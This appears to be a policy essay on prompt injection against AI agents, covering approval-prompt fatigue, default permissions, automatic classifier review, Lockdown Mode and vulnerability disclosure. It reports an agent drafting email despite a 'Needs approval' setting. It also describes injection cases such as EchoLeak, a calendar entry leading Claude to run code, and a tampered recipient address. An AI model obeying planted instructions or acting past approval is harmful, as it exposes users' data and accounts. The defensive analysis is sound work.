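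### How people answer a coding agent

Coding agents provide the most evidence on approval prompts because they ask for approval so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything. Plans appear less often than prompts and are easier to form an opinion about.

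An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts. To measure how carefully people review prompts, someone has to plant ones they should refuse.

Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary prompt changed into a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

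The 13.6% may be too low for people working on their own computers. The testers used a special environment with none of their own files at risk. In one older study of browser warnings, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had made them more willing to click through. Anthropic also published the result to justify approving actions automatically by default. Low stakes wouldn't by themselves explain the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. The decline fits the research on habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers.

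Smaller studies had similar results. In the screening for a study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. In a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

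Even careful readers often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, a prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The reports all come from cases where something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often approvals end badly.

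Developers who tire of approval prompts can turn them off with a setting called "--dangerously-skip-permissions". The name is itself a blunt warning, yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed. Some of those users may be working in disposable environments where little can go wrong.

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts more safely, because the agent has to ask only when it needs to exceed the sandbox's limits. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, a developer who used to answer 100 prompts a day would answer 16 and might read a larger share of them. A sandbox also needs upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability, and Anthropic concedes that anything needing network access breaks the isolation. Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough on its own, since Anthropic's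 testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

### How people supervise everyday agents

Most people who connect an agent to their email aren't programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

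That is far better than 13.6%, probably in part because the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless enough that people may have approved them deliberately. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the rest. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant read private messages it didn't need to see.

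Bad actions would probably be harder to catch in real use. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation deserved a refusal, so participants had a reason to stay alert. If one real prompt in 10,000 came from an injection (a hypothetical figure), someone who answered 20 prompts a day would see one about every 16 months.

Another group in the study wrote rules in advance, such as never deleting anything. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, so most decisions still required a prompt. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants reported feeling highly in control under every design, so that feeling is poor evidence of being protected.

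*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to real browser supervision, though it used manipulative websites rather than injections. Participants completed tasks on pages with tricks such as preselected boxes and hidden terms, either alone or while supervising an agent. Supervisors avoided the trick more often than people working alone in 10 of 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two.

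The gains came mainly from caution. Supervisors often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They noticed fewer of the tricks than people working alone, because they followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed what it did. When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, supervisors almost always examined the request. Prompts can therefore hold people's attention when they are rare and the action matters, at least during a short session with a researcher present.

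### Whether a user can see a hijack

Vendors' advice to users depends on a hijack looking different from ordinary work, so it works much better against some attacks than others. Anthropic tells users to "stay alert for suspicious behavior", and OpenAI asks users of Atlas to check that each action is correct and that any information shared is appropriate.

The resignation letter is the easiest case for an approval prompt to catch. OpenAI designed its agent to ask before consequential actions such as sending an email. A user who asked for an out-of-office reply and instead reads a letter of resignation addressed to the chief executive will refuse to send it, even if they have never heard of prompt injection.

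The reminder to Bob is harder to check. If an attacker has changed only the address, the prompt shows the right message with a plausible recipient. The user asked the agent to find the address, so they may not know the correct one. To check it, they would have to open the email the agent was supposed to read for them, and that may not help if the attacker wrote the email.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, the attack that hid a contract deadline left almost no visible sign. Few products would ask the user before marking a message as read, and the summary looked normal. Looking for odd behaviour also produces false alarms, because an agent comparing hotels has good reason to open websites its user has never heard of.

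People are also bad at judging how well they have checked an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the visible checks. The programmers found and repaired the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped, but experience with agents didn't.

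Obvious errors made participants more alert, though apparently not for long. When a task with a visible error came immediately before one with a hidden fault, participants caught the hidden fault half the time. With one correct task in between, they caught it one time in eleven. The groups were small, and the faults were coding mistakes, not attacks. A deliberately hidden attack would presumably be even harder to catch.

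Agents also sometimes act without showing a prompt, which leaves the user nothing to review. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They saw Claude create an email draft without asking, even though its email tool was set to "Needs approval". They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail freely. They conclude that frequent prompts can make users seem in control while the software makes some of the decisions itself. A draft is much less dangerous than a sent email, and both products may have changed since.

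### What review costs

Delegating a task saves time only if

D > S + R,

where D is the time to do it oneself, S the time to instruct the agent and R the time to review its work. In Yan's study, people spent about eight seconds on each of the 18 approvals. If an email takes ten minutes to write and one to read, reviewing it leaves most of the benefit. But if the user asks whether anything in the inbox is urgent, the only sure way to check the answer is to read the inbox, so R is about as large as D. The hidden deadline falls into that second group.

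The programmers who caught the hidden faults averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed them. One practitioner interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

A few well-placed checks can save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check stops an error before the agent builds on it. This supports choosing the points carefully, but it gives little support to approving every step.

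The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while the agent worked. Instead, they configured it beforehand, revised its plans and reviewed the results. This suits code because a programmer can usually discard a bad change before anyone uses it. An email agent needs its most important check before it acts, because an email can't be taken back once it has reached a stranger.

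### One layer among several

Willison doubts that ordinary users can make good decisions about these risks. When Atlas launched, he complained that its main defence seemed to be the user watching the agent at all times. The research largely supports him. People can reject a strange letter when an approval prompt shows it to them, but they can't watch an agent for long, and some hijacks have no visible signs.

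The companies reply that they don't depend on the user alone. Anthropic lists confirmation prompts alongside training, classifiers and the other safeguards described earlier. OpenAI also describes several layers of defense, and says that giving an agent narrow instructions makes attacks harder but doesn't eliminate the risk. An approval prompt that often fails can still be worth having as one of several safeguards.

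In the earlier invented example, 8,000 hijacks a year got past the other safeguards. If every one triggered a prompt and users refused 13.6%, about 1,090 hijacks would fail and 6,910 would succeed. Users would probably refuse fewer, because the attacks that get past a classifier tend to be the plausible ones. They would refuse more if the product showed prompts only for a few serious actions and described each in plain words, as Yan's simulation did.

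So the companies have a fair case for including prompts, but a weaker one for making the user responsible for everything the agent does. Prompts stop a seventh of the remaining attacks, which is too few to justify that much responsibility, particularly when the user never saw a prompt.

### Remove, guard, then warn

Safety engineers rank protective measures by how little they depend on people behaving well. Under ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, designers first remove a hazard if they can, then guard against what remains, and use warnings only for the risk that is left. For example, a designer might replace a blade with a process that doesn't cut. If that isn't possible, the designer encloses the blade, then puts a warning sign on the enclosure for any remaining risk.

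A designer can remove the hazard from an email agent by leaving out the ability to send. A guard would be code that allows messages only to addresses the user has already approved. The help page about suspicious behaviour is a warning. An approval prompt falls between a guard and a warning. The software holds the message until someone clicks, but it can't ensure that the person thinks before clicking, much like a machine guard that opens whenever a tired operator presses a button.

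Under this order, a warning can still be part of a good design if the maker has tried the stronger measures first. For example, someone who needs an agent to write to new customers can't use a fixed list of addresses, so a prompt that shows the recipient and the full message may be the best remaining protection.

American product liability law follows a similar order, since under the 1998 restatement a warning can't replace a reasonably safe design. In the restatement's example, a garbage truck's compactor severs a worker's foot after he loses his balance. Large red letters on the truck warned people to keep their hands and feet away, but he can still argue that the design was defective, because some people will foreseeably be inattentive or not motivated enough to heed a warning. A company that has published a 97% approval rate would struggle to argue that careless approvals were unforeseeable.

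## Default permissions

Default permissions are what an agent may do if the user changes no settings. Most people leave a product's settings unchanged, so for them the defaults determine which safeguards are on and how much a hijacked agent can reach.

If a share c of users change a setting, the average harm per hijack across all users is

(1 − c) × L₁ + c × L₂,

where L₁ is the harm under the default and L₂ the harm under the alternative. When c is 5%, the maker's choice of default counts nineteen times as much as the choices of everyone who opened the settings menu.

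### How few people change a setting

The usability researcher Jared Spool asked several hundred Microsoft Word users to send him their settings file. Fewer than 5% had changed any settings. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, and users told him they assumed Microsoft had a reason. Spool later learned that a programmer had simply filled the file with zeros.

People rarely change security settings either. Twitter reported that 2.3% of active accounts used two-factor authentication, a second check at login, in the second half of 2020. In 2021 Google began turning on its own version for people who had not asked for it. It enrolled more than 150 million accounts and reported that compromises among them fell by half.

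People do change defaults that get in their way. Some Claude Code users bypass approval prompts, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour among OpenAI staff who use Codex. A sizable minority had set Codex to run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which permits almost anything because Python can run whatever program the agent writes. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

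So a loose default mostly stays loose, while a strict one lasts only if people can get their work done under it.

### What five agents may do by default

The table gives the defaults for individual users. The Claude in Chrome entries come from Anthropic's safety page and its *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, which describes the newer of the extension's two side panels. The dots entries come mainly from OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). For Codex, Trębacz and colleagues give the limits, and OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, explains how to change them. Google set out its rules in the December 2025 security post on Chrome's agent, before the public release.

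| | Claude in Chrome, Cowork panel | Claude Code, auto mode | OpenAI's dots | Codex | Google's agent in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of entry | November 2026 | 2026 | December 2026 | April 2026 | December 2025 |
| Site access | Most sites; asks before financial ones | No fixed list; a classifier screens tool calls | Asks before each new site | Asks before using the internet | Sites related to the task; asks before sensitive ones such as banks |
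| Logged-in accounts | Uses the browser's existing logins | Can use credentials on the developer's machine | Starts with none; the user approves each sign-in, which then persists | Works on local files | Uses the browser's logins; asks before using a saved password |
| Network access | Live web | On, with screening | Live web, from a computer in the cloud | Off | Live web, within the permitted sites |
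| Purchases and messages | Asks before purchases; screens messages automatically | Classifier decides | Asks before payments and bookings; sends nothing during background research | Asks, since both need the network | Asks before either |
| Automatic approval | On | On | Off for new sites | Off | On for routine steps, after a second model's check |
| Blocked categories | Adult and pirated content | Whatever the classifier judges dangerous | Password changes and money transfers, which the user must do | Changes outside the workspace, unless approved | Sites unrelated to the task |

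The largest difference is in the logins. Claude in Chrome starts with access to every account the user is signed in to, unless the user creates the separate browser profile that Anthropic recommends. A dot starts roughly as if it had a separate profile, because its browser runs on OpenAI's computers and shares no cookies or saved passwords with the user's own. This advantage shrinks with use because each approved sign-in lasts until the site ends the session. After a few months, a dot may have open sessions at dozens of sites. Users can clear these sessions, but this is another setting few will visit.

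Dots also look for useful work when nobody has asked for any. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that this background research uses read-only tools in connected apps. *Dots har kommit till Sverige* (Techkoll, 2026) adds that a dot can't send a message or change anything until the research becomes an ordinary task. That default would stop the resignation letter. It gives less protection against theft if the dot also looks things up on the web during this research, because OpenAI's screening would then have to catch any stolen text in a web address.

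Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether the Chrome extension can make purchases. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of late August 2026, lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take even with the user's permission, but the Cowork announcement describes Claude as asking before it makes one.

The guide's list of prohibited actions also includes "Completing instructions from emails or web content", which is prompt injection. Ordinary code can't enforce that rule, for the same reasons that the vulnerability is hard to fix. A user who sees it listed beside a ban on emptying the trash may assume both are hard limits.

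Employers get different defaults again. Anthropic turns off Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, on its Enterprise plan until an administrator enables it. OpenAI first did the same with dots, its always-on agents, but according to its *Getting started with your dot*, eligible Enterprise workspaces have them from November 18, 2026 unless an administrator opts out. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirmed the change on December 2.

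OpenAI also sells workspace agents, which one employee builds and others use. By default, these agents need a person's approval before they change anything, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, but the agent's author can alter that. Colleagues who use the agent then get the author's setting instead of OpenAI's default.

### From human approval to automatic screening

The biggest recent change is in the row on automatic approval. In the original Claude in Chrome panel, the user approves a plan that names the websites Claude will visit, and Claude has to ask before departing from it. The Cowork panel has no plan to approve, and its default is "Automatically approve". Before Claude submits a form, sends a message or downloads a file, a separate check compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. After a block, Claude looks for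 a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking at every step.

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, but users have to enable it in settings. Codex works inside a sandbox, and when it wants to do something outside, a second model decides in the user's place. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

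1. 9,280 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval.
2. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses 7.
3. After four of the refusals Codex finds a safer way to continue. After the other three it stops and asks.

A person who would have answered 720 prompts now answers three. This largely ends prompt fatigue, and the person is more likely to read three unusual requests properly.

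The drawback is that a fallible model makes the other 717 decisions. On synthetic attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3%. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to matter. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of cases where the agent went too far without any attacker. Red-teamers still found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to ever give deterministic guarantees.

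Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven, which is a low standard for a classifier to beat. On the available evidence, automatic screening is the safer default for long tasks. It fails differently from human review, though, because a text that fools one copy of a classifier will probably fool many. A check against the user's request should catch the resignation letter, but it would be less likely to catch the reminder to Bob, where only the address is wrong.

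### Who is responsible for an automatic approval

When users approved each action, the claim that they were responsible for the results had some basis, because they had seen the action and could have refused it. With automatic approval, the maker's classifier reviews the actions instead, but users still bear the loss and the legal responsibility. Anthropic tells users on the same page that Claude screens its own actions by default and that they remain responsible for all of them.

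Anthropic can answer that the user chose to delegate and can switch to manual approval at any time. Its guide says that "no mode replaces your judgment" and advises people to supervise closely when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. But a user who watches closely enough to stop a bad message loses most of the benefit of automatic mode. Anthropic's own research, which shows that people review actions badly, also weakens its answer. If the company uses that finding to justify an automatic default, it can't easily hold users responsible for actions it stopped showing them.

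Responsibility could instead fall on whoever made the decision that failed. Users should answer for careless instructions and, to a large extent, for selecting "Skip all approvals", a mode in which, as the guide states, nothing checks Claude's actions. But if the maker's classifier approves a stranger's instruction under the maker's default setting, the maker made that decision. The current terms treat all of these users alike.

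Automatic approval is the safer choice, but it uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes because its checks take computing power. A user close to the usage limit therefore has a reason to skip the checks.

### How Lockdown Mode works

OpenAI's strictest protection for ChatGPT is off by default. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting meant to stop the last stage of a data theft, when the stolen text leaves. Suppose a user uploads a supplier's contract, and hidden in it is an instruction to open a web address that contains the user's bank details. With the mode on:

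1. The planted text still reaches the model, since Lockdown Mode does not filter what ChatGPT reads.
2. The model may obey and try to open the address.
3. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server never receives the address or the details in it.
4. Other ways out are closed as well. ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network, and deep research and agent mode are off. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live connections to outside services and changes to connected apps where these conflict with its protections.
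5. The planted text can still spoil the answer, for example by making the model leave a clause out of its summary.

The limits in steps 3 and 4 are deterministic because ordinary code applies them regardless of how an attack has influenced the model. Making the attack more persuasive therefore does not help it get past them. OpenAI entirely disabled features for which it could not give strong guarantees of this kind. Willison (2026) praised the design because no part of the barrier depends on an AI system that an attacker could subvert.

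Lockdown Mode has gaps, some of them deliberate. It does not change Codex's network access, memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. In employer-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises them against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might see. It also warns that data could still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but makes it easy to drop the protection just when a task needs the web.

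### Optional protection or protection by default

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the loss of function was worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

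The best argument for leaving Lockdown Mode optional is that it removes features people pay for. In the earlier invented example, hijacks cost the average subscriber 40 cents a year. Even if the mode prevented all of them, the saving would be small next to a $240 annual subscription, which people buy partly for those features. If it were on by default, most people would turn it off on the first day, and some would learn to turn off every protection they came across. The calculation leaves out private messages, which have no market price, and harm to people who aren't subscribers. Those harms would have to be very large to justify taking agent mode away from everyone.

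The argument for turning protections on by default is that many people who need them won't opt in. If 5% of users turn a protection on, it does nothing for the other 95%, and the 5% were probably careful already. An executive has a security department to recommend the setting, but a nurse with patients' details in an inbox, or someone hiding from a former partner, may have as much to lose and never have heard of it.

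OpenAI's reasoning resembles Apple's. In 2022, Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting for the very few people whom governments might attack with spyware. Such attacks are rare because the spyware is expensive and each use risks exposing it. Planting text on a public page costs almost nothing, and the text reaches every agent that reads the page, whoever the owner is. Being an unlikely target therefore protects users less against prompt injection than against spyware.

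Both arguments are weaker when the choice isn't all or nothing. Codex's network access is off by default, and a developer who needs a web page can approve a single request. Approval causes a delay, and Trębacz and colleagues found that many such delays lead people to grant full access. An email agent could, by default, read and draft freely but send only to people the user has written to before. That would remove much less functionality than Lockdown Mode does, and most users would seldom notice it.

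### Office macros and AutoRun

Macros, small programs stored inside Microsoft Office documents, were another useful feature that strangers could abuse. An accountant might use one to build a monthly report from a spreadsheet, but a macro can also download and run other software. The Concept virus spread through Word macros in 1995, and in 1999 Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book.

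For more than two decades, Microsoft relied largely on warnings to protect users from malicious macros. By 2010, Office opened a document with its macros disabled and showed a yellow bar with a button marked "Enable Content". Attackers got readers to enable the macros by adding text to the document that said it was protected and that clicking the button would reveal its contents.

In 2016 Microsoft reported that, in data from its business customers, 98% of threats targeting Office used macros. It gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, but left it off by default. In February 2022 it announced that it would block these macros by default in five Office programs on Windows.

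The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloaded files. When Office finds the label on a file with macros, it blocks the macros and shows a red bar with no button to enable them. A user can still remove the label in the file's properties. Microsoft began the rollout in April, withdrew it in July after customers complained, and resumed about two weeks later with clearer instructions.

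The security firm Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Most users did not yet have the new default, so many attackers must have changed tactics in anticipation of it. A separate decision to disable an older type of Excel macro also contributed to the drop. By spring 2023, macros had almost vanished from the campaigns Proofpoint tracked.

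Attackers switched to other kinds of files. Over the same months in 2021 and 2022, campaigns using Windows shortcuts and container files, such as disk images and archives, rose by nearly 175%. Files inside a disk image often did not inherit the Mark of the Web. Microsoft closed one such gap in November 2022, and attackers turned to OneNote, a note-taking program whose documents could carry other files. Microsoft began blocking dangerous types of embedded files in OneNote in 2023. Proofpoint's counts show that the default nearly ended a technique that warnings had failed to stop for a generation, but they don't measure how far total infections fell.

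The effect of changing a default is easier to measure with AutoRun. This Windows feature used to start a program automatically when someone plugged in a USB stick that contained the right file, and worms such as Conficker spread that way. In 2009 Microsoft offered users of Windows XP and Vista an optional download that turned this off for USB sticks. In February 2011 it began delivering the same change through Windows Update. By May, Microsoft's malware removal tool was finding malware that abused AutoRun 59% less often on XP and 74% less often on Vista than in 2010. Other defences may have contributed to the drop, but the change had already been available as an optional download for eighteen months before Microsoft began delivering it through Windows Update.

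In both cases Microsoft kept the feature and blocked one dangerous combination. Macros still ran in a company's own files, and CDs could still start by themselves. Few people needed macros from strangers, so most users lost nothing by the default. Reading strangers' text is a large part of an agent's job, so it is harder to choose a combination to block. The closest equivalent would be to block irreversible actions after the agent has read such text, using ordinary code to track what it has read. Attackers would then look for ways to do harm that the block doesn't cover, as they did with disk images, and the agent's maker would have to keep extending it.

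### The EU's rule on secure defaults

From December 11, 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require products to reach the market with "a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. The only stated exception is for tailor-made products, where the maker and a business customer may agree otherwise. Consumers can't waive the requirement by accepting terms of use, but the Act doesn't stop them from loosening a setting afterwards.

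The Act doesn't define a secure configuration, and the requirement depends on the maker's risk assessment, so a product doesn't have to ship with its strictest setting. The maker of the browser extension in the earlier example could defend automatic approval as a secure default with evidence that its classifier stops more attacks than people do. It would have a harder time defending default access to every logged-in account, because a separate profile is technically simple and the maker's own help page recommends one.

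An optional lockdown would raise a similar question. Once a company has built a stronger protection, it can no longer say that none was feasible, and an authority could ask why it is off by default. The company could reasonably cite loss of function if the lockdown disables the agent entirely, but that would be a weak reason to leave off a setting that most users would never notice.

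## Disclosing a flaw that cannot be patched

Users need to know what the agent is vulnerable to in order to judge a default setting or a warning, and they depend mostly on the maker to tell them. The software industry has an established routine for disclosing flaws, but it is based on the assumption that a patch is coming.

### The ordinary routine

Coordinated disclosure usually works like this:

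1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the maker.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch, while both sides keep the details secret.
3. The maker releases the patch and publishes a notice, normally with a severity score, a list of affected versions and a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.
4. Users compare the list with what they run, and update.

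The secrecy in step 2 is tolerable because it is temporary. Many researchers set a deadline after which they publish the flaw (Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days), so a maker that is slow to fix it risks publication while its customers are still exposed. Attackers also learn about the flaw from publication, but by then users can protect themselves by updating.

Prompt injection as a class is already public knowledge, and users have no safe version to install. A disclosure deadline puts no pressure on the companies, because they already describe the problem on their own help pages.

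Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability should get a number in the CVE catalogue even if no fix is available. But the rules count vulnerabilities as separate if each is "independently fixable", so two holes that need two repairs get two numbers. Nobody can repair prompt injection as a whole, but makers can repair the individual routes by which an injection does harm, such as a link that carries data out, so the catalogue lists those routes.

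The catalogue could in theory give the whole class one number. Its rules require a single number when many products use a function that cannot be used securely, and someone could argue that a language model reading strangers' text is such a function. The entry would be accurate but nearly useless, because it would list almost every general-purpose agent as affected indefinitely, and no administrator could ever mark it as resolved.

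Disclosing a flaw can help even when no patch exists. Buyers can compare products, users can keep an agent away from their bank accounts, and bad publicity can push a maker to improve. The maker also gains a record of having warned people, which may help it in a later dispute. Buyers need comparable figures and users need to know which tasks are dangerous, but almost any warning can serve as a legal record if it is vague enough to cover whatever goes wrong.

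### What companies publish about injection

In February 2026, VentureBeat compared what three companies had published about their current models. Here, a surface is a place where the agent works, such as a browser or a coding tool.

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate by surface | Yes | Benchmark scores only | Improvement over earlier models only |
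| Effect of repeated attempts | Yes, up to 200 | No | No |
| With and without safeguards | Yes | No | No |

Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet", but a buyer can't estimate risk from that description. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 97% of indirect attacks. Robustness scores like this make differences look small. For example, going from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of the successful attacks.

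In 2025 Meta reported that LlamaFirewall, its free set of safeguards, cut the attack success rate on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. Microsoft helped run a competition in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant, and released more than 200,000 of their attacks. This information is useful to developers, but it doesn't show someone choosing an assistant how often attacks succeed against the product on sale.

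Economists have argued that the market might get companies to disclose flaws without a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, buyers will assume the worst of any seller who stays silent, so nearly all sellers will disclose. This works only if buyers can verify and compare what sellers tell them. With prompt injection they mostly can't, because each company picks its own attacks and its own definition of success. A company that publishes a bad number may then look worse than one that publishes none. For example, Willison could call Anthropic's 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate only because Anthropic had published it.

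Even Anthropic's figures omit data on real incidents, such as how many customers' agents obeyed a planted instruction last year and what harm resulted. Privacy doesn't justify withholding totals. Companies have a better reason to be cautious about disclosing how they caught attacks, since attackers could use those details, but a quarterly count would reveal little.

Buyers also don't know how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. No finite test can measure this, but a company can publish the share of scenarios broken after one, ten, a hundred and a thousand attempts. If that share is still rising at a thousand, buyers know that the last figure isn't the maximum.

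The attack success rate should also apply to the configuration the buyer will use, and outsiders need permission and time to check it. Anthropic published rates near zero for Claude Code's auto mode. A few months later, in September 2026, Willison drew attention to an attack on auto mode that Johann Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

### Whether a successful injection is a vulnerability

Makers and researchers often disagree about whether an injection counts as a vulnerability. EchoLeak is the best-known injection that a maker accepted as one. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files, leak confidential data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft finished its patch in May and the researchers published in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365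 Copilot*.

The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by attackers exploiting it. The catalogue record, which GCVE reproduces, has only a dash for the affected version. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install and no version to check.

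Microsoft's patch was a mitigation because it closed only one chain of weaknesses. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences in a row, including Microsoft's injection classifier. Willison (2025) saw it as a variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed three more Copilot flaws that could expose data and said it had mitigated all of them, according to PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday*.

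In February 2026, Anthropic declined to act on a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Claude to other programs and run with the user's full privileges. The security firm LayerX had reported that a calendar entry written by a stranger could lead Claude to run the stranger's code on the user's computer. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum score of 10 and counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 users. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the list of attacks a maker thinks its product should withstand.

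Anthropic reasoned that users choose these extensions themselves, and that the attack works only on someone who has also allowed the extensions to run without prompts. It advised the same caution as with any third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that AI tools need deep access to be useful, yet their makers don't consider themselves responsible when that access causes problems. He wants agreement on who is responsible for each layer.

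Anthropic had treated an earlier report differently. In July 2025 another firm, Koi Security, reported that three of Anthropic's own extensions were vulnerable to injection from web pages. Anthropic confirmed the finding as high severity, with a score of 8.9, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. As in the LayerX case, an attacker could run code on the victim's machine. But these extensions had pasted text into commands without neutralising it, a conventional programming error much like the one behind SQL injection. Anthropic corrected the error in version 0.1.9, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop Extensions enabling remote code execution*. In the LayerX case, each part worked as designed and the danger came from combining them, so there was no faulty line of code to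 correct.

A vendor may also fix a flaw only in part. LayerX reported a different flaw to Anthropic on April 27 and complained that the company had issued only a "partial" fix, according to CyberScoop.

Makers seem more willing to call something a vulnerability when they can fix it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, as of March 2025, distinguished vulnerabilities, where a loophole "requires a fix", from abuse risks that are "often inherent to product features". *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, ten accepted reports and four excluded them. Vendors that excluded any kind of AI flaw most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or behaviour they considered expected (seven). Two said they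 couldn't patch the problem. The policies date from August 2025 at the latest, and vendors have been revising them quickly.

Both sides can cite the CVE rules. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detector is normally not a vulnerability, so fooling a classifier doesn't count by itself. EchoLeak counted because it could leak data. A well-documented change that a user makes to the default settings normally doesn't count either, which supports Anthropic if LayerX's attack required such a change. But the rules forbid refusing a CVE number merely because the product uses AI, and those who assign numbers are supposed to lean towards assigning one when they can't decide.

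They also recommend a number when people other than the maker have to act or assess the risk. By that standard, the case for a number was stronger for the LayerX finding than for EchoLeak. Microsoft's customers could do nothing about EchoLeak except wait, but users of Claude's extensions could remove an extension or turn the prompts back on. After Anthropic declined to act, only those users would. Anthropic's answer to LayerX mostly addressed who should deal with the flaw, which is a separate question from whether the flaw exists.

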